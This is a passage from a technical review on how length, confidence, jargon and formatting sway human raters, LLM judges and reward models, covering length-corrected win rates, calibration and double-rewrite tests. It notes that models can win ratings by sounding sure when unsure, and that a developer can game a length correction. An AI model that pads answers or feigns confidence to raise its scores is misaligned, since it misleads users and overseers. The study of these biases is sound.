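The function σ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models, and the last term allows for instructions that are harder for one of them. In the middle term, ℓ is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first.

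After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Suppose two models are equally strong, the length coefficient φ is 1, and one model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the longer answer wins 68% of the time. Without that term, each model wins 50% of the time.

With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same changes in instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places in the ranking, while an open model from Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell 8. The rank correlation with people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

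The correction did not entirely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length one model was told to aim for, and the model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%. A dishonest developer could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the gain, but the win rate still reached 12.2%.

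Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies a similar correction to people's votes. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the site's Bradley-Terry regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens give a value of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

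Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold phrases. If one unit of the length feature is one standard deviation, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win about 56% of the time. This modest advantage was enough to reorder a close ranking. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models did not move.

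Like the covariance, a length coefficient does not hold quality fixed, so it does not measure the incentive Δ. If voters prefer long answers because those answers explain their reasoning, the correction removes credit that the model with longer answers deserved. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials. The method also needs models whose answers overlap in length. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI's small image-and-text model averages about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B averages 1,284. Their length distributions overlap by 2.2%, so the company concluded that it could not compare the two models at equal length.

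A correction for one kind of conversation may not suit another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style affected votes differently when models could search the web, so in August 2025 the site made the uncorrected ranking the default for search. The regression is easy to extend. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone, and in May 2026 Arena added a term for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left.

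### Confidence, vocabulary and polish

A confident answer sounds more intelligent than it should if it is wrong more often than its tone implies. We can measure this by grouping answers by stated confidence and checking how many in each group are correct. A model is well calibrated if the two figures match, for example if about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

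| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | −10 points |

The average stated confidence is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.2 × 55, or 81%, but only 71% of the answers are correct, so the model is overconfident by 10 points overall. A common alternative, expected calibration error, averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs, which gives 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 10, or 14 points. The signed 10-point figure is better for testing whether a model sounds too sure, because underconfident answers also increase the calibration error. Neither figure shows whether confidence is informative. A model that gave 71% confidence for every answer here would have no error on either measure, but its confidence would not help anyone spot the wrong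 answers.

Most chat answers don't include a confidence percentage. A researcher can prompt the model for one, but it may give 70% for an answer it introduced with "definitely". Readers' estimates of how confident the answer sounds are a better measure for the first column, as long as the readers aren't told whether the answer is correct.

Public results for current models are more informative about accuracy than about calibration. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes a ranking that combines voters' preferences with the correctness of the claims in each answer. Most OpenAI models rise under this adjustment, while Anthropic's fall or stay level. Arena concludes that people generally prefer Anthropic's models but that OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual. Voters are evidently responding to something besides accuracy. It could be confidence,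 but it could equally be warmth or clear writing, since the ranking does not measure how sure an answer sounds. Anthropic's finding of misplaced confidence in Claude Opus 5 is more direct evidence about calibration, but Anthropic describes it as occurring in "a surprising number of cases" rather than giving a rate, so it can't be used to compare models.

Technical vocabulary is harder to score. Liu (2026), in a blog analysis of 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes, used a readability grade as one of the measures of style. The best-known grade of this kind, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, estimates the years of American schooling that a text requires:

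$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The plain answer about exercise from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is one sentence of 10 words and 24 syllables, so its grade is 16.6, roughly the end of a university degree. Replacing "cardiovascular" with "heart" lowers the grade to 10.7. A formula this sensitive to one word is unreliable for short answers, and in answers of any length it doesn't distinguish necessary technical terms from decorative ones.

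Another approach is to replace each technical term with a plainer one and check whether the answer loses anything the question called for. In the longer exercise answer, "muscular fortification" counts as excess because "stronger muscles" means the same thing. "Resistance training" is not excess, because it tells the reader which exercise strengthens muscles. "Cortisol" is debatable, because lower cortisol is a more specific claim than less stress, but few people asking a general question need that detail. Two or more people should make these judgements separately so the researcher can report how often they agree.

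To measure structure, a researcher can count headers, lists and bold phrases, as LMSYS did, and then remove them to see whether the answer becomes harder to use. A comparison of five phones may well need a table. But when Borisov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the command that shows the state of a Git repository, it put an unnecessary heading above `git status` and followed it with sample output and several variations. YapBench ignores formatting marks, so researchers studying polish have to count them separately. They also have to look for polished wording, such as DeepSeek V3.2's "That's an excellent question!" in reply to a question about who discovered penicillin.

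Researchers should measure long-windedness and sounding intelligent together. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) examines how prompting a model for one style can shift others. A researcher who asks for shorter answers to study length may therefore also change how expert those answers sound.

### Other reasons for long answers

Excess length, once measured, still has several possible causes. One is that models write more when they are unsure, which Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) call verbosity compensation. According to Borisov and colleagues' summary of that work, models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. Wordier answers tended to be less accurate and were more common when other signs, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words, indicated uncertainty.

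This explanation doesn't fit all of the YapBench results. Naming the largest planet should be easy for any of the models tested, yet several added Jupiter's diameter, its mass and a comparison with Earth. Uncertainty better explains the long replies to vague messages, which don't make clear what the user wants. Even there, rewards may also contribute, because a rater who sees several guesses may find a useful one.

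Length could also be a cause of errors, since a longer answer gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. *The Virtues of Brevity* reports that when a reasoning model produces several solutions to a problem, picking the shortest works well. That result fits both explanations, because a model may also write less when it finds a problem easy. Telling them apart requires changing the length and measuring the effect on accuracy.

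*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tests how limiting the length of answers affects accuracy. Hakim ran 31 open models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He gave those problems to three small and four large models, with limits such as 50 words for a mathematical solution. The large models' median output fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points. The large models overtook the small ones on the school mathematics and science problems but did not close the gap on reading comprehension. When Hakim asked for the answer alone, accuracy fell for models of both sizes, so some of the text beyond the answer was evidently useful.

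The 26-point gain is probably too high. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, partly because he chose large models that were especially prone to the problem. He also chose 115 problems on which large models had done unusually badly with the standard prompt, and on such problems almost any new prompt would tend to help the large models and hurt the small ones. A reworded prompt with no length limit would have tested for this, but the experiment did not include one. The lack of improvement on reading comprehension suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. Even if the full gain is real, the 115 problems are only 7.7% of the total, so it would add about 2 points to overall accuracy if brevity did no harm on the rest. Hakim suggests that RLHF made the large models wordy, but he did not test this.

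Training data can also make answers longer or shorter without any change in a reward. DatologyAI trained pairs of small image-and-text models that differed only in their data. One model in each pair learned from examples the company had selected to be concise and correct. The company's figures imply that the largest model trained on these examples wrote answers about half as long as its counterpart's, and it was 14 points more accurate. Data selection is DatologyAI's business, so it has an interest in this result, but the comparison shows that imitation can greatly affect length.

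Models from different developers can also take different approaches to the same task. *Why does GPT write 5x more code than Claude?* (Fable, 2026) analysed about 30,000 programs that models wrote for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. (Fable shares a name with Claude Fable 5, one of the models compared.) GPT-5.4's median program had 968 lines and Claude Opus 4.8's had about 130. Comments made up less than 3% of the lines in both cases, so they don't explain the gap. Recent GPT models typically trained many candidate models, wrote code to choose among them and added fallbacks for failures. Recent Claude models usually chose one method and wrote it compactly, often with several statements on a line. Counting statements instead of lines reduced the average gap from 3.8-fold to 2.6-fold.

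Much of the remaining gap depended on how long the models reasoned before writing code. GPT-5.5's median program grew from 202 lines without reasoning to 517 at the highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.8's grew only from 102 to 129. Longer programs did not reliably score higher. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 0.878, with a median of 156 lines. GPT-5.5 scored 0.849 with programs about three times as long, and GPT-5.4, which wrote the most code, scored 0.776.

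Claude models can be more long-winded than GPT models. On YapBench's one-line coding prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added about 440 characters and GPT-5.2 added 21. Until mid-2025, Claude models also wrote longer WeirdML programs than GPT models did. Comparing two developers' models can't show whether data, reasoning settings or rewards caused a difference in length, because the models differ in all three at once. To isolate the cause, a researcher needs versions of one model that differ in a single stage of training.

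## How to test whether human raters reward these traits

RLHF can make a model long-winded or overconfident only if those traits raise its scores, which come from the choices of human or AI raters. Researchers have used two methods to test whether people prefer these traits. Some change the length or tone of an answer and measure how readers respond. Others search existing preference data for what distinguishes the answers that raters chose. The experiments are better at showing causes, but most measure how much readers trust an answer, which may not predict whether they would choose it. Preference data contain actual choices, but the two answers in each pair usually differ in many ways at once.

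### How length and confidence affect readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on both features in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice or trivia questions, then present each answer in nine styles. The styles combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A total of 179 people in the United States each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was correct.

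Readers trusted an answer more when it sounded surer and when its explanation was longer. Steyvers and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. The factor was over 100 for each step up in stated confidence, over 100 for a short explanation versus none, and 25 for a long explanation versus a short one. The effects are therefore very probably real, but Bayes factors don't measure how large they are.

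The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. There was also no sign that it helped readers spot wrong answers. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that a reader rated the correct one as more likely to be right was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey.

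The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of length. It is reasonable for readers to rely on stated confidence when it indicates whether an answer is right. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if raters choose by tone, a model can also score well by sounding sure of an answer it is unsure of.

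Some kinds of extra text help readers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, and varied whether each answer was correct, had an explanation and had links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them were judging explanations by more than length.

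Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether visible reasoning misleads people who cannot check it. They recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw something different alongside the answers:

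| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

These figures don't support as strong a claim as the one in the paper's abstract, that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness". The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points but didn't change acceptance of wrong answers. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, which could easily be chance because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements.

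Tone can make false claims more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to Liao and Sundar, a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the assistant as a mechanical system without judgement.

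The same experiment varied whether participants could check the information. Penn State's article on the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), reports that a warning icon had little effect and that trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, which nearly half did when verification was optional. The article doesn't give the size of either effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) similarly found that a chatbot's warmth increased agreement with its incorrect answers even though users had fact-checking tools. Warmth and a conversational manner are different from sounding intelligent, but these results show that style can affect belief when the content is wrong.

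### From trust to ratings

These experiments matter for training only if raters tend to choose the answers they trust, and there is some evidence that they do. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations also led people to rate the model's justification as better and its answer as easier to act on. Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) measured satisfaction, which is closer to a preference rating than trust is. In *Can you imagine?*, they found that people were more satisfied with a customer-service agent when it seemed more human, and that false statements then reduced their satisfaction less.

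But people can trust an answer without liking how the model presents it. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted correct answers about equally often whether they saw the model's full reasoning or an argument for the answer. Yet they found the full reasoning helpful 56.5% of the time and the argument 83% of the time. Within the group that saw the full reasoning, trust and ratings did go together. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose reasoning they found helpful and only 35.6% of the rest. So trust may predict ratings well for one kind of text and poorly across different kinds. (The helpfulness question was about understanding how the model reached its answer, which is narrower than overall preference.)

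Rating answers also differs from judging whether to trust them. Participants in most of these experiments saw one answer at a time, and Palod and colleagues paid a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement. A preference rater sees two answers side by side. Seeing both might make padding easier to notice or make the shorter answer seem incomplete.

The people giving the ratings also differ. Developers select and train many of their raters, while the experiments recruit members of the public and Arena's voters are users asking their own questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that selection, training, pay and task design affect the quality of rating data. A preference found among voters may therefore be weaker or absent among a developer's raters.

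In a better test, the same raters would choose between a long and a short version of an answer and separately estimate the chance that each is correct. If they still favoured the long version when they thought both equally likely to be correct, greater trust in its accuracy could not explain the preference. Human choices between counterfactual pairs, which researchers also use to check reward models, come closest to this design.

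### Finding features in preference data

The difficulty with preference data is knowing which features to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds features without a list chosen in advance, and applies it to seven datasets.

They first convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but as numbers that nobody can interpret. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this difference into 32 features that often have a recognisable meaning. About four features are active for a typical pair. For example, one feature might be active whenever one response uses emojis and the other does not.

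Next, the researchers name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference. A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the smaller model's judgments don't correlate with the feature's actual values. They check this because a language model will readily produce a plausible description of a meaningless feature.

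The last step tests whether each feature predicts which response the rater chose:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell\big)$$

Here z_j is the value of feature j for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and b_j shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice at equal length. The researchers convert b_j into a change in win rate. These are some of their results for formatting, tone and confidence:

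| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes from Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
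| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 points |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Says the answer depends on the person | +1 point |

The results for confidence are mixed. Reddit users favoured definitive answers, but PRISM's raters, who often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, rated them lower. In HH-RLHF, the feature with a large penalty combines expressing uncertainty with avoiding the question. Raters could reasonably dislike only the avoidance, so the penalty doesn't necessarily show that they dislike hedging. Formal language has no consistent advantage either. Together these results are evidence against a general human preference for answers that sound intelligent, but raters may still have that preference in particular settings.

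The formatting result is much larger. At equal length, the more formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time and the less formatted one about 40.5%, a difference of 19 points. A Bradley-Terry reward model that reproduced this preference would score the more formatted response higher by ln(0.595/0.405), or about 0.38. At β = 2, training on that gap would roughly double the odds of a formatted response.

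This seems to conflict with LMSYS's regression on Arena votes, in which headers, lists and bold type had very small coefficients. The results probably differ because LMSYS controls for the strength of each model, while Movva and colleagues control only for length. If better models use more formatting, part of the 19 points reflects their better answers. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, on which formatting may matter less. The 19 points are therefore best read as the advantage of formatted answers, and the advantage of formatting itself is probably smaller.

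The method reveals less about length because the researchers hold it constant. They report that without this control, features resembling length are among the preferred ones, which fits the length effect in LMSYS's regression. They also removed the objective questions, so the results can't show whether raters reward misplaced confidence, since that requires knowing which answers were wrong.

A dataset can only show a preference for a trait if its responses differ in that trait. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, so they vary in style and tone. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted for diverse values, and their style is fairly consistent. If both responses in every pair are long and confident, raters' choices can't show whether they prefer either trait. Anyone who finds no preference for length should therefore check how much the lengths varied.

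There is good reason to take the 32 features seriously, although a reward model can evidently learn something from the data that they miss. On average, they achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four active features matched 60.4% of these explanations, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

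### Written principles and simple programs

Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and colleagues, compresses a set of choices into written principles, which might include "choose the more detailed answer". A language model proposes the principles and can then apply them to new pairs of responses. People can easily read and dispute these principles, but the method depends on the model proposing the right explanation. The sparse autoencoder method starts from measured differences between responses and uses a language model only to name them. Movva and colleagues report that their features did better than Inverse Constitutional AI.

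*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to write each suspected pattern as a small program, such as one that checks whether a response has more than a certain number of list items. The model does not see which response won. Every program is then run on the data, and only patterns that predict the label in one part of the data and again in another are kept, to guard against chance findings. Unlike a description in words, a program also gives the same result for a response every time.

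They applied this search to RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. The search found patterns in length and formatting without being told to look for them. In Focus, one of the benchmark's six parts, the rejected responses tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, the opposite of what complaints about verbosity would lead one to expect. In Ties, another part, length changed a response's odds of being chosen by a factor of two. In the part that tests whether models follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

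These findings show that automatic searches can detect length effects, but they are weak evidence of what raters usually prefer, because RewardBench 2 is a test set, not a record of ordinary rating work. A model also may not learn a pattern even when it is strong in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a pattern that multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on it.

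### When length stands for something else

Every method that infers people's reasons from their choices has trouble telling which difference between the options mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student chose Brown for its small classes and not because it comes first in the alphabet, but the choice alone fits both explanations. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and treats every difference as an equally plausible reason.

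Length is especially hard to separate from completeness, as with the half-hour figure in the long exercise answer, so correcting for word count can also remove credit for completeness. Researchers can instead count the correct and relevant points in each response and compare pairs with equal counts. If raters still prefer the longer response in more than half of these pairs, the number of such points doesn't explain their preference.

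Another remedy is to show raters statements of what a model would infer from each choice and let them correct those statements. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on moral dilemmas and films, in experiments with about 450 people each, and the corrections improved predictions of later choices. A rater who picked a long answer for its half-hour figure could delete the inference that they like long answers. They have not tested such corrections on chat responses, which may be harder. The 15 dimensions their method found for chat responses captured only about 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17% in the other three subjects they tried. People are also often poor at explaining their own choices, so a rater's correction is useful but inconclusive evidence.

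Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause raters' choices, which limits how much these tests matter for training. If raters want completeness but length is easier for the reward model to detect, the reward model may reward length anyway. Training would then encourage verbosity even though the raters have no preference for it.

### Tired and strained raters

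Raters' preferences may also change while they work. Someone who has compared answers for six hours may stop checking facts and choose whichever answer looks more thorough. They might equally start to favour short answers because these take less effort to read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express such effects by letting the chance of a choice depend on the rater's state s. The reward model then learns from the average over all the states in the data:

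$$\bar{P}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[P_s(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose fresh raters have no preference between a long answer and an equally good short one, but tired raters pick the long one 62% of the time. If tired raters make 40% of the choices, the long answer wins 54.8% of the time overall, and the reward model scores it about 0.19 higher. If tiredness instead pushed half of the raters toward long answers and half toward short ones, the effects would cancel.

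Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If any two of 1,000 choices have a correlation of 0.01, the average of all 1,000 is only as precise as the average of about 91 independent choices (1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.01)). Agreement between raters doesn't rule this out, since people who are tired in the same way may agree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on distress, which they suspect makes raters favour emotionally validating answers. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who moderate content or label it for safety, with less from people who rank chat responses. But the same workers may rotate between these jobs and carry the effects with them. The idea could extend to whether fatigue affects how raters judge length, but nobody has shown that this happens.

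A company that employs raters could test this fairly easily. It could show some of the same pairs near the start of one rater's shift and near the end of another's, in random order, and check whether the preference for the longer answer changes. It could also vary time limits in the same way, which would help to interpret experiments on how well hurried evaluators judge a model before and after RLHF. The test is harder for outsiders because the available datasets often include timestamps, but many lack reliable rater identifiers, and they rarely record hours worked, breaks or what a rater had read beforehand.

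## How to test whether reward models reward these traits

A reward model can learn something its raters never intended, so it needs to be tested separately. It is easier to experiment on than people are because it can score thousands of texts quickly. A researcher can change one feature of an answer and measure how much the score changes. The public evidence comes from open reward models and from chat models used as judges.

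### Why correlation is not enough

Checking whether longer answers score higher across a large set can be a misleading test of whether a reward model rewards length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five open reward models. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the four newer models had a positive rank correlation between length and score, from 0.27 to 0.47. But among 64 answers to the same school maths question, their correlation was almost zero, and when the researchers padded correct maths answers, all four models became less likely to score them above wrong ones.

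These results are compatible, because the longer answers in a varied benchmark may also be more complete. Removing the overall correlation doesn't solve the problem either. Fein and colleagues tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that reduced the average correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to compare, the average correlation was 0.10 without the correction and 0.12 with it.

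Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, built a test in which they knew the right answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should not respond to the first letter of a review, but a comparison of average scores suggested that an initial vowel lowered the score, because the model was penalising the typos. This false effect grew as the researchers added more typos.

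### Rewriting an answer twice

A better test uses a language model to rewrite each answer so that only one feature changes. But language models tend to change other things as well. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a review start with a consonant and change nothing else. The review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would wrongly attribute the 2-point increase to the initial consonant. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

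For verbosity, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Take a response to a prompt, such as the plain answer about exercise.
2. Have a language model make it longer and change nothing else.
3. Have the model shorten that longer version, again changing nothing else.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
5. Show the same two texts to people and record which they prefer.

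The original response is not part of the comparison. If y⁺ is the version with the feature added and y⁻ is the version with it taken out again, the average difference over n prompts is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

This estimates Δ, the incentive, as long as the two versions are equally good.

Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects of rewriting cancel on average under two conditions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, for example by correcting typos whether it is lengthening or shortening. Those changes must also affect the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the feature, so that a typo lowers the score equally in long and short answers. The first condition is doubtful for length. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one, so the two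 versions would still differ in content.

On several leading open reward models, the method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a comparison of averages did. The paper concludes that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### How often reward models and people disagree

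Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 queries for each feature and had GPT-4o write and rewrite the responses. Four reward models trained on the same public preference data scored the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

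The paper uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+}) > r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, the reward model picks the long version in six and the human majority picks it in three. If those three are all among the model's six, miscalibration is 30%. If none of them are, it is 90%, although the skew is the same in both cases. The target for skew should be the human rate, not 50%, because people may have good reasons to want more or less of a feature.

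The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration for this feature was only about 13%. A reward model's strong preference for a trait is therefore not enough to show that its preferences differ from people's.

Jargon is the closest of the five features to sounding intelligent. The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, so they didn't favour it overall. But people preferred it only 20.9% of the time, so the models were probably rewarding jargon enough to offset the loss of quality. Miscalibration for jargon was above 50%, which means the models matched people's choices no better than a coin toss would. These figures also imply that in at least 11 pairs out of 100, people preferred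 the technical version and the models scored the plain one higher, so the scores were evidently a poor guide to when a technical term is useful.

Miscalibration was also above 50% for vagueness, and the reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. The three chat models differed from people most on length and vagueness. They chose the more sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

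### How a slight tilt becomes a consistent preference

To see where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it. The researchers also calculated how the difference in each feature correlated with choices between the rewritten versions. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model moderately favoured them (+0.36).

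Part of this can happen even if a reward model fits its data perfectly. Bradley-Terry training turns a 54.4% preference into a score gap of about 0.18. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model with that gap scores the jargon version higher every time, so its skew is 100%. Skew measures how often one version scores higher, not by how much. Best-of-N selection also ignores the size of the gap, so a slight preference among raters can decide every choice between answers that are otherwise nearly equal in score. The size of the gap does matter in RLHF, but Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in preference data.

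Length gives the best evidence that reward models exaggerate what raters want. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the new pairs, so a change of readers can't explain why the reward models favoured longer answers and people did not. The evidence is weaker for structure and jargon. The preference for structure rose from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% for reward models in the rewritten pairs, but people's preference rose too, perhaps because a list stands out more when nothing else differs. The reward models favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is lower than the training share, and the new readers liked jargon much less than the original raters had. So raters' preferences don't fully explain what a reward model rewards, but how much the model adds varies by feature.

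### Long answers and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers so they could hold correctness fixed. For each school maths problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and a wrong one, averaging 184. It then padded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. In a separate test on four sets of questions, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and measured how far the reward models' accuracy fell.

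| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins after repair | Fall in accuracy from hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 points |

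DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on these problems and mostly gave the longer answer a higher score. The four newer models favored shorter answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Scoring a 477-word solution to a school problem somewhat lower is reasonable, since most readers would find it tedious, but scoring a wrong answer above it is harder to defend. However, the long answers came from a single rewrite, so any clumsiness it introduced would also lower their scores.

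The penalty for length may also be limited to maths. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses that people had already ranked. They removed a feature from the better response, added it to the worse one, and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. When the feature was length, 38.2% of AllenAI-Llama-8B's correct verdicts flipped, as did 15.5% of Skywork-Llama-8B's. The respective figures were 35.2% and 20.4% for attractive formatting, and 20.7% and 6.3% for assertive wording. Some of these flips are probably noise, since across all the features tested, Skywork-Qwen-8B's verdicts changed from right to wrong 270 times but also from wrong to right 200 times. Even so, AllenAI-Llama-8B evidently doesn't penalise length everywhere, so testing it only on maths would give a developer the wrong impression.

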